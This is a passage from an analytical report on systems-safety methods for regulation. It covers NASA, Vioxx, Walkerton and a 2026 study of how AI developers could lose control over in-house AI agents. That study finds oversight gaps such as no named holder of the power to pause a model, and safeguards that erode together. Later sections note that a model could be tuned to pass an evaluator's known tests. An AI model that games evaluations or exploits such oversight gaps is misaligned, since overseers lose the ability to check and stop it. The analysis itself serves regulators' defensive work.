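The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that STPA can find what a group of experts finds. It is weaker evidence that the experts could not have found the rest, and it does not show whether a longer list is more useful. The MIT team itself had to shorten its list. It classed support for the new authority as a matter to check immediately, because the authority could not last without it, and the search for the warrant holders' successors as one for later.

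### Simulating the loss of control

A control structure shows who should control whom at one moment, but not how that control might weaken. The MIT team modeled this with system dynamics, which simulates feedback loops and delays. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, as when interest makes a bank balance grow faster. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as a thermostat does.

*Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) begins with a simple model of the shuttle programme. In it, a run of successful launches makes managers complacent, so they spend less on safety. Accidents usually take years to follow, so the cuts seem harmless at first. NASA should therefore examine safety most carefully when a programme seems to be going well.

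To study the new authority, the team linked nine smaller models and ran the simulation 200 times, varying the authority's characteristics by up to 30% in either direction. In more than 75% of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, although complacency slowly reduced its effectiveness. In the others, its credibility rose quickly and then collapsed. Accidents brought more money for safety, but by then the authority had too little standing to make much use of it. The 75% figure depends on the range of variation the team chose, so it is not a forecast of NASA's chances.

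The simulation was more useful for choosing warning signs. The number of incidents under investigation gave an earlier warning than waivers, which accumulated only when risk was already rising fast. As that number grew, overworked staff investigated less thoroughly and fixed less, which led to more incidents. The number can be misleading, though, because it stays low if nobody reports problems. Dulac and colleagues suggest also watching whether the authority can still recruit the best engineers, who know which jobs have influence.

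The worksheet for licensing agency (b) listed a rising number of waivers as a revealing sign. If the NASA model is right, that sign would appear late, so a legislature should also ask about the number of open investigations and the quality of recruits. But Dulac and colleagues had not yet tested their indicators on NASA itself or any other agency.

The modelling also identified a weakness in the authority's independence. Warrant holders had their own budgets and managers, which protected them from pressure over costs and deadlines. The trusted agents who supplied much of their information lacked this protection because they also worked for the projects. Boeing employees who did certification work on the 737 MAX for the FAA were in a similar position.

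In the model, giving outside contractors more work hardly changed the risk until NASA could no longer supervise them properly, after which the risk rose steeply. The tipping point would be different for an AI agency that contracts out its evaluations, but the agency could at least check regularly whether its own staff can still repeat an evaluator's tests.

### The drug regulator and Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *A case study of Vioxx using STAMP* (Couturier, 2010) gives an estimate of 27,000 American deaths, although Leveson cites a similar figure for heart attacks and deaths combined.

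Leveson, Couturier and colleagues name two losses in *Applying System Engineering to Pharmaceutical Safety*: a drug harms patients, or patients do not get the treatment they need. Their hazards therefore include useful drugs that nobody develops, that the FDA refuses or delays, or that patients cannot afford. A drug regulator can cause harm by refusing a drug as well as by approving one. They contrast this with a missile, which is usually safe as long as nobody launches it.

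The control structure runs from Congress through the FDA to drug companies, doctors and patients. Researchers, medical journals and insurers also take part. Inside the FDA, one office approves new drugs and another monitors them afterwards. The gap analysis found no obvious gaps here. The difficulty was that the FDA, the companies and the doctors all had to watch for side effects, so each could rely on the others to notice them.

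The law also discouraged companies from running studies that might find evidence of harm, because they had to report any such evidence to the FDA. A duty to report dangerous capabilities could similarly discourage AI developers from testing for them. The example agency would do better to specify the tests as well as the reporting.

The dynamic models of prescribing had two main loops. In one, sales paid for marketing, which led doctors to prescribe more. In the other, side effects should have led them to prescribe less, but this loop was much slower, and doctors had written millions of prescriptions before anyone recognised the first severe effects. People from the industry, the FDA, medicine and universities reviewed the models, but much of the data needed to run them was secret or did not exist, so Leveson and colleagues used them only to reason about the direction of effects.

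They applied the models to a law Congress passed in 2007, after the withdrawal. The table's last column adds what each verdict suggests for agency (b).

| Change in 2007 | Expected effect | Suggestion for agency (b) |
|---|---|---|
| FDA can change labels and demand safety studies | Faster action on evidence of harm | Let it change licence conditions and order tests |
| Better records of side effects | Earlier warnings | Collect incident data from hospitals and other users |
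| Company fees help pay for safety monitoring | More staff, but a budget that depends on the companies | Pay for monitoring from taxes |
| Many new duties for the FDA | Possibly less safety if staff are stretched | Fund each new duty |
| Fewer exemptions for advisers with conflicts of interest | Less bias, but fewer qualified advisers | Make the posts attractive to independent experts |

The analysis found that most of the changes would help, which Leveson and colleagues admit was not very surprising. The warning about fees was less obvious, and it applies even more strongly to AI. With five developers paying equal fees, the agency would lose a fifth of its fee income if one left the market.

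More broadly, they criticized Congress for changing only the FDA. Doctors still got much of their information about drugs from the companies' marketing, and the FDA's monitoring office still only advised the office that had approved the drugs. An AI law that reformed only the licensing agency would likewise leave hospitals dependent on what developers tell them about a model.

### Good faith and capture

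"We do not assume that anyone is malevolent," Leveson and colleagues write. They think that people often make bad decisions because they face conflicting pressures or do not know what the effects will be, and that blaming them does not show what to change. This premise gives Merck the benefit of the doubt. In her account of the case, Leveson notes that the company published only 17 of the 20 heart attacks among Vioxx patients in one trial. Merck said the other three had happened after the trial ended. An independent check of trial data would help whether or not the omission was deliberate, so the analysts did not have to settle the matter. But a form reminding companies to include late results would do little to stop one from leaving them out deliberately.

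After the withdrawal, politicians and journalists in Britain blamed the country's drug regulator, saying that the industry had captured it. Heims and Moxon (2024), in *Mechanisms of regulatory capture*, tested this claim against official records, some obtained through freedom of information requests. They looked for three ways capture could have happened.

- **Personal advantage.** One expert on the regulator's advisory committee was also a consultant to Merck and led a British trial of Vioxx. He left the room when the committee discussed the licence, but the chair asked him to stay for a later discussion of safety. He took no part in that decision, and the committee recommended stronger warnings.
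- **Too much information.** Merck's application filled 270 volumes. The regulator's staff nevertheless assessed it competently and demanded more data, and they later relied largely on independent studies when they strengthened the label.
- **A shared outlook.** Both the regulator and Merck trusted randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, more than studies that observe patients in ordinary care. Most scientists do too. But companies control most trial data, and the early warnings came partly from the other kind of study.

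Heims and Moxon conclude that capture was limited. They attribute the slow response mainly to real scientific uncertainty, the preference for randomised trials and the industry's control of trial data. They had no full transcripts of meetings or records of informal conversations, so they cannot rule out private influence. The new label came more than six months after the committee's recommendation, a delay that might reflect pressure from the company.

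This partly supports the assumption of good faith, but only for British officials, because the study did not examine Merck's intentions. The study also did not fully test the effect of industry funding, the pressure that most worried the American team.

An analyst using STPA could easily have listed "the regulator strengthens the warning too late" as an unsafe control action, with capture and excessive caution about evidence as possible causes. These causes need quite different remedies, because stricter rules on conflicts of interest would not have made officials trust observational studies. STPA alone would not have shown which cause was responsible. The British study did so by examining in detail what the officials had read and decided.

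### Designing controls for drinking water

In her 2004 report, Leveson used STPA to design a control structure from scratch for public drinking water in Ontario, Canada. The hazard was contaminated water reaching the public. Local utilities needed laboratories to test their water, and the laboratories could report either to the utility alone or to both the utility and the environment ministry. Leveson preferred reporting to both because a utility might pass on wrong results or even falsify them. AI evaluators could similarly send their findings to the agency and the developer at the same time.

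Leveson compared her design with the system that failed in the town of Walkerton in May 2000, when bacteria in the water killed seven people and made 2,300 ill. A laboratory test had found dangerous bacteria, but the laboratory told only the utility's manager, because it considered the results confidential, and he concealed them. She argues that the accident would probably not have happened under a structure like hers.

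The earlier events at Walkerton suggest that direct reporting would not have been enough. Between January and April 2000, another laboratory warned the ministry five times about bacteria in the town's water. The ministry telephoned the utility, accepted its assurance that it was fixing the problem and did not tell the local health officer. The ministry needed a duty to retest the water as well as a second source of information.

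Earlier government decisions had weakened the ministry. Ontario had laid off 900 of the 2,400 staff responsible for environmental monitoring, testing, inspection and enforcement. In Leveson's dynamic model of the water system, cuts in oversight cause accidents only after a delay, as in the shuttle model, so politicians feel safe making more cuts.

### What hindsight supplied

Walkerton is a weak test of foresight because the team already had a detailed accident report when it designed the controls, as Leveson acknowledges. It is hard to tell whether the team would have guarded against false reports from the utility without knowing that the utility had made them. The Vioxx diagram has a similar problem because it leaves out pharmacies and treatment guidelines on the grounds that they played no important part in the events, which an analyst in 1999 could not have known.

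The NASA study is better evidence because it was a search for failures that had not yet happened. Even there, an accident investigation had identified the need for an independent authority. AI regulators have no comparable accident to learn from, so they will have less help deciding which of many possible failures deserve attention.

The Vioxx case also shows that harm can be hard to recognise while it is happening. Heart attacks are common among the older people who took the drug, and some of the painkillers in the comparison studies later proved to carry similar risks. An AI agency could have the same trouble telling whether a model has made cyberattacks more frequent when attacks are already common. It could decide in advance what evidence would justify a suspension, and whether it would act before a controlled experiment was available.

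It would also need data from outside the developers. An FDA scientist studied Vioxx using records that Merck did not control, covering 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, an American health care organisation. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be incident records from hospitals, banks and cloud companies. Somebody would have to start collecting them in a common format before the agency needed them.

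## What systems-theoretic analysis has found in AI governance

The MIT team that studied NASA could read the agency's internal plans, but people outside an AI company usually have only what it publishes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an analysis can learn from published material, and it is probably the fullest analysis of this kind so far. It examines a generic developer that uses its own AI agents in-house to write code. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably restrict, check, reverse or stop the changes an AI makes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm.

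They set aside fault trees and bow-ties because both methods need a clear top event, and a company might lose control gradually, without one. They set aside FMEA because it examines parts one at a time, and they were looking for problems in how parts interact. They also rejected numerical risk models because no catastrophic loss of control has happened and there is no agreed way to break one down into steps.

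Carlucci and colleagues cite Koessler and Schuett's review to support their choice of method, although Koessler and Schuett recommended bow-ties more strongly than STPA. Carlucci and colleagues also did not try the older methods on the same material, so their choice rests on how the methods work in principle.

### Company policies read as a design

Their first method was System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), from a 2015 MIT thesis by C. H. Fleming. Analysts use it to check a system before it is built. They start with a "concept of operations", an early document that describes who will control what, and with what powers and information. They then ask whether each control loop is complete, whether somebody holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers can coordinate.

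AI companies do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one. They combined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the companies' risk reports, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. They left out bills that had not become law. They recorded a gap wherever they found no answer in these sources, except for practices so universal that a lack of any mention would not suggest they were absent.

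A second pass compares the resulting requirements with research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts, and marks each requirement as met, violated or unknown. The company would have to disclose more information before outsiders could judge the unknown ones.

### Powers without a named holder

The first pass produced about 50 items across a control structure with 21 rows, each recording one controller's action. The public documents were fairly detailed about day-to-day enforcement but much less so about who sets policy. Carlucci and colleagues found no named person or team for four of the 21 actions.

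| Action | Feedback described in public | Duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the policy on which sensitive internal resources a model may use | None | No |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and summarise it every quarter | None | Yes |
| Pause or restrict a model, or switch to a weaker one | None | No |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | The incident itself | Yes, within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |

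For the two legal duties, the lack of a named person matters more for preventing a breach than for punishing one. SB 53 binds the company, whichever employee was supposed to file the report. But the company could lose much of its 24-hour reporting window if its staff first have to settle who may contact the regulator. The lack of a named person is more worrying for the power to pause, because no outside deadline forces anyone to use it.

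The public documents also describe four mechanisms that enforce rules on AI agents, such as limits on what they can access. Carlucci and colleagues could not find out who writes those rules and keeps them up to date. A mechanism can work perfectly while enforcing a rule that suited an earlier model but is now outdated. The main later check is code review, where reviewers consider one change at a time, so they could approve a long series of small relaxations without anyone judging the combined effect. Routine waivers cause the same problem in the licensing agency.

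Finally, they found a named executive who could let staff use a new model before a full audit, but nobody named to cut deployment back. The second half of this finding seems somewhat overstated, because their table gives that executive the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. However, no named person can withdraw a model after staff have started using it. That gap is narrower but still serious, since a company would need to withdraw a model in an emergency. Agency (b) of the example regime could close it by making every licence holder name a person with that power and a deputy.

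Carlucci and colleagues stress that a gap in the public record may not be a gap in practice, since a company may have assigned all these jobs without announcing it. A real company may also lack a practice that appears in their document, because the document combines companies into a generic developer, which has a practice even if only one of them describes it. They add that other analysts would probably have drawn a different control structure from the same sources.

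### Safeguards that weaken together

A company could fill all these gaps and still gradually lose control. To study this, Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book. The analyst describes the work as a set of activities, called functions, and records what each one takes from the others, such as inputs, resources or rules. The analyst then asks what happens if several functions vary at once, each within its normally accepted range.

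In the model, the safety team and the company's leaders form one function that sets policy for all the others. They decide what AI agents may do, how much review their work needs and what should trigger an alert. Suppose the company is busy and has had few incidents in the past year. Managers grant a few exceptions, drop alerts that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules alone while the amount of work to review grows. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures lie behind all of them, so the safeguards all weaken together.

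In the earlier example of three independent barriers, each fails one time in ten, so a problem gets past all three once in 1,000. If each barrier slips to failing one time in five, a problem gets through eight times in 1,000. An auditor who checked only one barrier would see its miss rate double, although the chance of a problem getting past all three had risen eightfold. This can happen even if the barriers share no evaluator and their failures remain independent from case to case.

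Carlucci and colleagues have not shown that this has happened at any company. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but the team had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to go. The method also assumes that people are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not suit a party working against the controls.

The finding suggests that a regulator should ask for regular figures on how safeguards are working, since a published framework can show that a safeguard exists but not whether it has weakened since. Carlucci and colleagues recommend reporting how many exceptions are in force and how old they are, how much work the available reviewers have, and how long staff take to act on an alert. Because the details could help an attacker, they would publish only totals or redacted figures and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. They note that current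 AI regulation does not generally require such figures. The example agency could make reporting them a licence condition and review them together, since a small change in each may matter more than a large change in one.

### A city's algorithm register

Researchers in the Netherlands were able to check some gaps from the inside. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues studied a Dutch city's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms the city uses. They chose one entry, Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare benefits and recommends a decision to a caseworker. Avola is far simpler than a frontier AI model, but its governance includes risk assessments, a complaints procedure and an outside watchdog, much as an AI regime would.

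The eight participants were four people from the city, two from the municipal ombudsman (who mediates between residents and the city) and two from civil society organisations. Six of them, two from each group, annotated the researchers' draft map of the control structure. The researchers then merged the six maps and carried out the STPA themselves.

Civil society staff added ways to complain outside the city's own procedure, such as the courts and the data protection authority. They also asked who had carried out the risk assessments, and for which version of the software. City staff added the politicians. Aldermen had commissioned both Avola and the register, and they rely on the risk assessments when deciding whether to approve a system.

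The ombudsman's staff added the least to the map, mainly organisations and counsellors residents could turn to for help. They doubted that mapping suited their work, which starts from what has happened to a person. One of them said the contact between resident and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

The register entry listed two impact assessments by the city, on data protection and on fundamental rights, but not their findings or participants. The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. In it, the answer to a question about error measures was that errors do happen but are too marginal to quantify. So this gap was real, at least in the city's own paperwork, although de Troya and colleagues allow that the software's developer may have tested it more rigorously. The missing aldermen, by contrast, did have a role, but the register left it out. The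 four powers without a named holder at AI companies could be either real gaps or omissions in the documentation.

The STPA produced four linked scenarios. In the first, a caseworker accepts a wrong recommendation based on out-of-date records, and a resident loses benefits. In the second, the city treats the resident's complaint as an isolated case and doesn't notice that other people have had the same problem. In the third, the ombudsman cannot find out how the program's legal rules were tested. In the fourth, a civil society organisation therefore lacks the evidence to go to court. A right of appeal thus gives residents little protection unless somebody has kept the records an appeal would need.

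These scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment they read. No caseworkers or benefit applicants took part, although the first scenario depends on a caseworker's decision. De Troya and colleagues conclude that nobody could have identified the hazards from the register alone. That is plausible, but they also had interviews and an internal document, and this access may have helped as much as the mapping did.

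If the example agency kept a public register of licensed models, an entry reading "safety evaluation: yes" would do little to help a hospital decide whether to rely on that model. The entry should at least give the evaluator, the date, the version tested and the main results.

### Organisations and regulators in earlier work

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA for AI products in *From Silos to Systems*. They applied it to a system that warns of infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and image generators that artists use for storyboards, and found that the method needed few changes. A common organisational problem in these cases was that developers often build a model on data another team collected earlier, and have no regular way to tell that team about faults. Developers might also receive the wrong safety requirements, or too little time to meet requirements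 before a launch.

Their main contribution to governance is what they call an accountability chain, which connects each harm to the people who could have prevented it. An agency could use one to decide whom to address in an order. Regulators play little part in the analysis, except as a source of requirements.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, considered how STPA could fit into AI companies' existing procedures. For example, if an action becomes unsafe only when a model has a certain ability, the analysis shows where the company needs a capability threshold. The company's emergency procedures also give the analyst control actions to examine.

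Regulators have a larger role in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues' December 2025 account of loss of control, which is based on STAMP. Their detailed analysis leaves out the management and regulatory layers, but they do consider how those layers supply the safety limits that an AI system's operator is supposed to enforce. A regulator may set no limits, perhaps because governments or companies cannot agree on them. It may also set limits too vague to turn into operating rules, or let good ones go out of date.

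A regulator may also relax its rules too early, after some years without an accident. Such a period is weak evidence of safety. Five years would pass without a serious accident about 33% of the time if the chance of one were 20% a year, and about 77% of the time if it were 5% a year. Five such years therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only about 2.4.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues also describe operators who know they should shut a system down but are unwilling to. Shutting it down might lose revenue, interrupt a public service that depends on it, or damage the reputations of managers who backed it. The account comes from reasoning about a general control loop, and its worked example, an intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats, is hypothetical.

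### How far the work reaches

So far this work covers single companies, public bodies and particular products. Carlucci and colleagues drew their system boundary around the developer and left societal losses to a higher-level analysis. Nobody appears to have published a full STPA of a national AI regime or an AI treaty.

The closest work to a systems-theoretic analysis of AI governance is *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System*, a self-published and unsigned chapter on the global economy and politics of AI. It lists 14 kinds of controller, including governments, investors and AI companies, along with 65 unsafe control actions and nine loss scenarios. Some of its findings depend on this broad scope. For example, an analyst studying a single company would probably miss its finding that competition authorities mainly look at mergers, while a few firms may be gaining control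 of computing power through long-term contracts that merger reviews don't cover.

The chapter is less convincing as an STPA. Its controllers include capital markets and a "global polity", neither of which can give orders as an agency can. It has only nine scenarios for 65 unsafe actions, about seven actions per scenario, which leaves little room for tracing causes. The chapter also claims that the system will respond as predicted if somebody adopts one of its 22 remedies, a forecast that STPA cannot support.

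Other work at this scale is less detailed or uses different methods. In 2024, risk modellers at the British government's AI Security Institute started from a generic control structure in Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*. One of them later published a simplified version for AI, in which regulators, courts and insurers share a single box above company leadership. *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI* (2026) simulates the feedback between AI capabilities, public harm and regulation, but does not go through each controller's decisions as STPA does.

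A government that wanted a full analysis could begin with a draft law, since STECA is designed for plans at that stage. STECA would reveal gaps even in the short description of the example regime, which does not specify who can lift a suspension under (b), or who decides under (c) that an inspector's finding amounts to a violation. The treaty would be much harder to analyse than the law, because each state would have to show the other's analysts how its own agencies work, or accept a diagram with one half based on public documents.

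## Why the methods fail when the regulated party adapts

When an engineer coats a pipe against corrosion, the corrosion does not move to another pipe. A developer that wants to avoid a licence may well look for another way round once the agency closes the first one. The argument that the four methods fail against such a party runs in three steps:

1. The methods treat a failure as an event with a stable cause or a stable rate.
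2. A strategic actor, meaning a party that sees the safeguards and chooses its conduct in response to them, decides what to do after the safeguards are in place.
3. The rate of each failure therefore changes when the safeguards do, and an analyst who holds the rates fixed will misjudge what a new safeguard achieves.

The first step applies more to FMEA's occurrence score and to fault trees with probabilities than to STPA, which uses no rates. The second is true of many parties to a published law but not of everyone in a regime, since a clerk who overlooks a filing is not responding to anything. The third holds only if the actor has another route and the means to take it.

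### Two routes past a safeguard

Suppose a company that wants to evade the example regime can hide a training run abroad, which works with probability 0.5, or disguise it at home, which works with probability 0.4. An analyst estimates from records that evaders go abroad 70% of the time and stay at home 30%, and therefore puts the chance that an attempt succeeds at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.47.

The government now proposes a crackdown abroad that would cut the first route's chance to 0.1. The analyst keeps the 70% and 30% and predicts that the risk will fall by 0.28, to 0.19. But an evader who always takes the better route had a chance of 0.5 before the crackdown and has 0.4 after it, so the real fall is 0.10. Almost two-thirds of the predicted gain disappears, even if the analyst was exactly right about the crackdown's effect on the first route.

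| Plan | Risk with fixed 70% and 30% | Risk if the evader picks the better route |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Cut the route abroad to 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Cut the route at home to 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Cut both to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The fixed percentages can also lead the analyst to pick the wrong plan. If the government could spread the same effort over both routes and bring each down to 0.25, the analyst would rank that plan below the crackdown abroad. Yet it is much better against an evader who can choose between the routes.

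Real evaders will often fall between the two columns, because some may have no contacts abroad and some will misjudge their chances. If half of all evaders cannot change their habits and the other half always pick the better route, the risk after the crackdown is about 0.30.

Adaptation can also make a safeguard work better than predicted. An evader who would only make an attempt with at least a 45% chance of success would give up after the crackdown, and the risk would fall to zero. Fixed percentages leave out both deterrence and switching, so the risk estimate can be too high or too low.

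### The dispute over the bioterrorism assessment

Risk analysts have argued about this for almost 20 years, mostly over one American assessment. A 2004 presidential directive called for regular reviews of biological threats, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed the first in 2006. The review ranked 28 biological agents by risk to help the government decide where to spend money on defence. Its model was an event tree, which starts from a first event and branches into what might happen next. Some of the branches were choices by terrorists. Experts estimated the probability of each choice, and the model multiplied those probabilities along each path.

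DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The review committee's final 2008 report recommended against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. Its most important objection was that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". The model based its probabilities on past events, but terrorists plan ahead and adjust to any weakness they see. The committee suggested models that calculate which choice would serve the attacker best. It also complained of mathematical mistakes and needless complexity.

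Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, imagine analysts applying DHS's bioterrorism risk model to the attacks of September 2001. The analysts would have assigned small probabilities to the choice of target and the choice of weapon, and multiplying them would have made the risk look insignificant. The multiplication itself is valid. If a group is sure to attack and has 100 equally likely plans, each plan has a 1% chance. But an official who dismisses each plan as unlikely will be unprepared for an attack that is certain to come.

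DHS (2008) replied to a draft of the report, and some of its answers were good. It said the analysts had discussed the terrorists' aims and ways of deciding before they estimated the probabilities, so the estimates already allowed for an intelligent opponent. According to DHS, one committee member had defended this approach at a meeting in 2007. DHS also objected that the committee's alternatives assumed an attacker who always knows which choice will do the most harm. Even the US government, with its elaborate models, cannot always predict that. The attackers' beliefs are what matter, and nobody has much data on them.

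Other parts of the reply are less convincing. A simpler analysis that DHS ran in parallel confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities, but that is reassuring only if it modelled attackers as responding to defences. DHS also found only one real mathematical error, which it said did not affect the results. It had a stronger point when it asked why the committee had become so much harsher, since the interim report had called the method adequate but incomplete.

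The department's main answer works for ranking today's threats but not for choosing defences. An analyst can put everything known about the terrorists' cunning into one number, which may be right for existing defences. But when an official uses the model to test a new defence, the number is no longer right unless the analyst re-estimates it for that defence. In the two-route example, the 70% could be accurate until the crackdown.

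Gregory Parnell, who had chaired the committee, and two colleagues at West Point then compared the two approaches. Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* (2009) quotes his conclusion that treating an adversary's decisions as random can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them. The three still thought probabilities were useful for judging what adversaries can do, how vulnerable targets are and how bad the consequences would be.

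In 2010 Barry Ezell and four co-authors defended the department's approach. Ezell and one co-author had earlier polled experts for the department's reply. All five argued that every probability, in terrorism as in engineering, depends on what the analyst currently knows. They measured risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times its consequences.

### Rankings that defeat themselves

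Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered with several invented cases. In one, the defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work, so he chooses the third. His choice makes the ranking wrong, since the attacks at the top now have no chance of happening. In another case, the attacker is unsure what will work and tries whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then predict the attack as well as an expert's.

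Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. Suppose plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or from each to 200,000. If the attacker can learn little beforehand, he will probably choose B, and protecting against B alone is the better choice. But if he can find out whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that he learns it won't and turns to A. Protecting against both plans then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for protecting against B alone.

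Their most useful case for a regulator concerns past records, the kind of evidence an agency would probably trust most.

| Attackers | Route A: successes | Route B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Route B is easier than route A for both groups, and its overall success rate is lower only because the unskilled attackers used it most. A defender who sees only the bottom row will strengthen the defences on route A, where attackers have succeeded four times as often. If the new defences push everyone from A to B, each group will succeed about twice as often as before. An AI agency could make the same mistake with its enforcement records if well-funded developers favoured one way of evading the law and amateurs another.

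Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot account for facts that the attacker knows and they don't, such as which attackers were skilled. Their point seems right, but Gerald Brown had sat on the review committee, and invented cases can show that a method may mislead but not how often it does.

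Later work has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011) applied several techniques to one problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. It found that an attacker's choices are hard to predict mainly because the attacker adapts to the defender. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) is more favourable to probabilities than the 2008 report. It accepts their use for adaptive opponents, with large uncertainties, and suggests that narrower questions may help decision makers more, such as how likely a particular detector is to register a given level of radiation.

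In *Modeling Cyber Adversaries*, Jha (2026) still calls reasoning about opponents who adapt a "persistent methodological problem". But in *Modeling Adversary Decisions in Nuclear Security Risk Analysis*, Reinhardt and Jha blame the known failures on poor practice and think probability theory can handle such opponents. Their view is compatible with most of what the critics said in 2008, since the committee's own alternatives also used probabilities. In practice, it matters whether the analyst works out the opponent's choice afresh for each defence considered, and none of the four methods, as engineers normally use them, includes that step.

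### What breaks in each method

In an FMEA, adaptation makes the occurrence and detection scores unreliable. A detection score rates how hard a failure is to notice when nobody is hiding it. A random check of cloud companies' records will find honest mistakes in counting a training run's operations, but a developer that undercounts on purpose will do so where no such records exist.

A remedy for one failure mode can also make another more likely, and the team will normally miss this because it re-scores only the row it has fixed. Suppose legislators extend the example law to distilled models, which lowers the occurrence score for distillation from 7 to 3 and its risk priority number from 448 to 192. Some developers who would have distilled a model may now train one in stages, each below the threshold. If that raises the occurrence score for training in stages from 5 to 8, its risk priority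 number rises from 210 to 336. The team should therefore re-score every row that would give a developer the same advantage.

The treaty's fault tree treats smuggling chips, using an old stock and misreporting at a declared site as separate events with their own probabilities, but a state that has decided to cheat chooses among them. The tree's 8.8% chance of an undetected run also accounts for the possibility that the state never tries. If a state is determined to cheat and can get smuggled chips, only intelligence or whistleblowers could reveal the run, and the chance that both miss it is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

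The priorities also change. In the fault tree, making a hidden old stock less likely lowered the result considerably. Against the determined state, eliminating old stocks achieves nothing as long as smuggling is possible. Closing both routes leaves only misreporting and cuts the state's chance of success to 6%. The chip register is therefore very valuable, but only if it covers both new and old chips.

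A bow-tie diagram shows its barriers as fixed and auditable, but a party that knows how an audit is done can arrange to pass it. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The cars passed, so regulators had good evidence for a barrier that was absent in normal driving. A developer could similarly tune a model to the evaluator's known questions, so the evaluator needs some tests that the developer hasn't seen.

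The causes on the left of a bow-tie may not be separate. A developer that wanted its weights to be public could leave its servers unguarded and report the unlicensed release as a theft.

### Controllers with motives of their own

STPA holds up better in some ways, because in its third step analysts identify when a decision would be dangerous without estimating how often anyone makes it. The weakness is in the fourth step, where analysts usually look for causes such as late feedback or a wrong process model. These causes explain why a controller that is trying to keep the system safe might fail.

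A captured agency may have none of these problems. Suppose its head knows exactly what a model can do but leaves the licence in force because he hopes to work for the developer. The third step still identifies "the agency does not suspend the licence when the model is dangerous". But the usual remedies, such as faster incident reports, would give him better information about a danger he has already decided to ignore. An analyst could list the head's hope of a job as a cause, but the method does little to prompt this, and the good-faith premise of the Vioxx study discourages it.

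Capture undermines the other methods as well. The agency's staff would probably supply the detection scores for an FMEA and report which barriers on a bow-tie are working. A captured agency has reason to make both look better than they are, so someone outside it should check at least a sample.

The controllers may also have made the gap themselves. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but put no limit on how many a country could build. The delegates chose that tonnage partly because Britain wanted to keep its newest large cruisers. The missing limit on numbers suited the governments, and they lacked no information about it. An analyst using STPA could easily have spotted the gap, but might then have looked for missing information to explain it. If the two states in treaty (c) exempted training runs for military use, better feedback would not persuade them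 to remove the exemption. The analyst can still say what the gap allows and who gains from it, which may help voters or other governments to object.

### Evasion, gaming and lobbying

The naval treaty also shows three ways of adapting that call for different responses. Italy and Japan evaded the limit by completing some cruisers over 10,000 tons and declaring them to be within it. All five signatories gamed the measure lawfully by building cruisers up to the limit. At the London conference of 1930, Japan tried to change the rule by pressing for a larger share of heavy cruisers.

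Inspection and penalties work only against evasion. If a developer keeps a training run just below the threshold in law (a), a perfect inspection will confirm that it has obeyed the law. The legislature has to change what it measures, or add a second test, and then expect developers to adjust to that too.

Lobbying is harder to fit into any of the methods, because the analyst normally takes the rule as given. In the two-route example, it is a third route. A company that gets the threshold raised no longer needs to hide anything, and closing the first two routes gives it more reason to try. The treaty's fault tree would not show a successful campaign to raise the cap. But lobbying is legal and sometimes improves a rule, for instance when a developer points out that the threshold catches harmless models. The sensible safeguards are disclosing who asked for a change and getting an independent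 opinion on its effects.

Parties that don't want to cheat also adapt. Brown and Cox argue that American government backing for terrorism insurance, introduced after 2001, gave the owners of power grids and pipelines less reason to protect them. If a government promised to compensate hospitals for attacks carried out with AI models, some hospitals might put off replacing their old computers.

### The lists as a map of options

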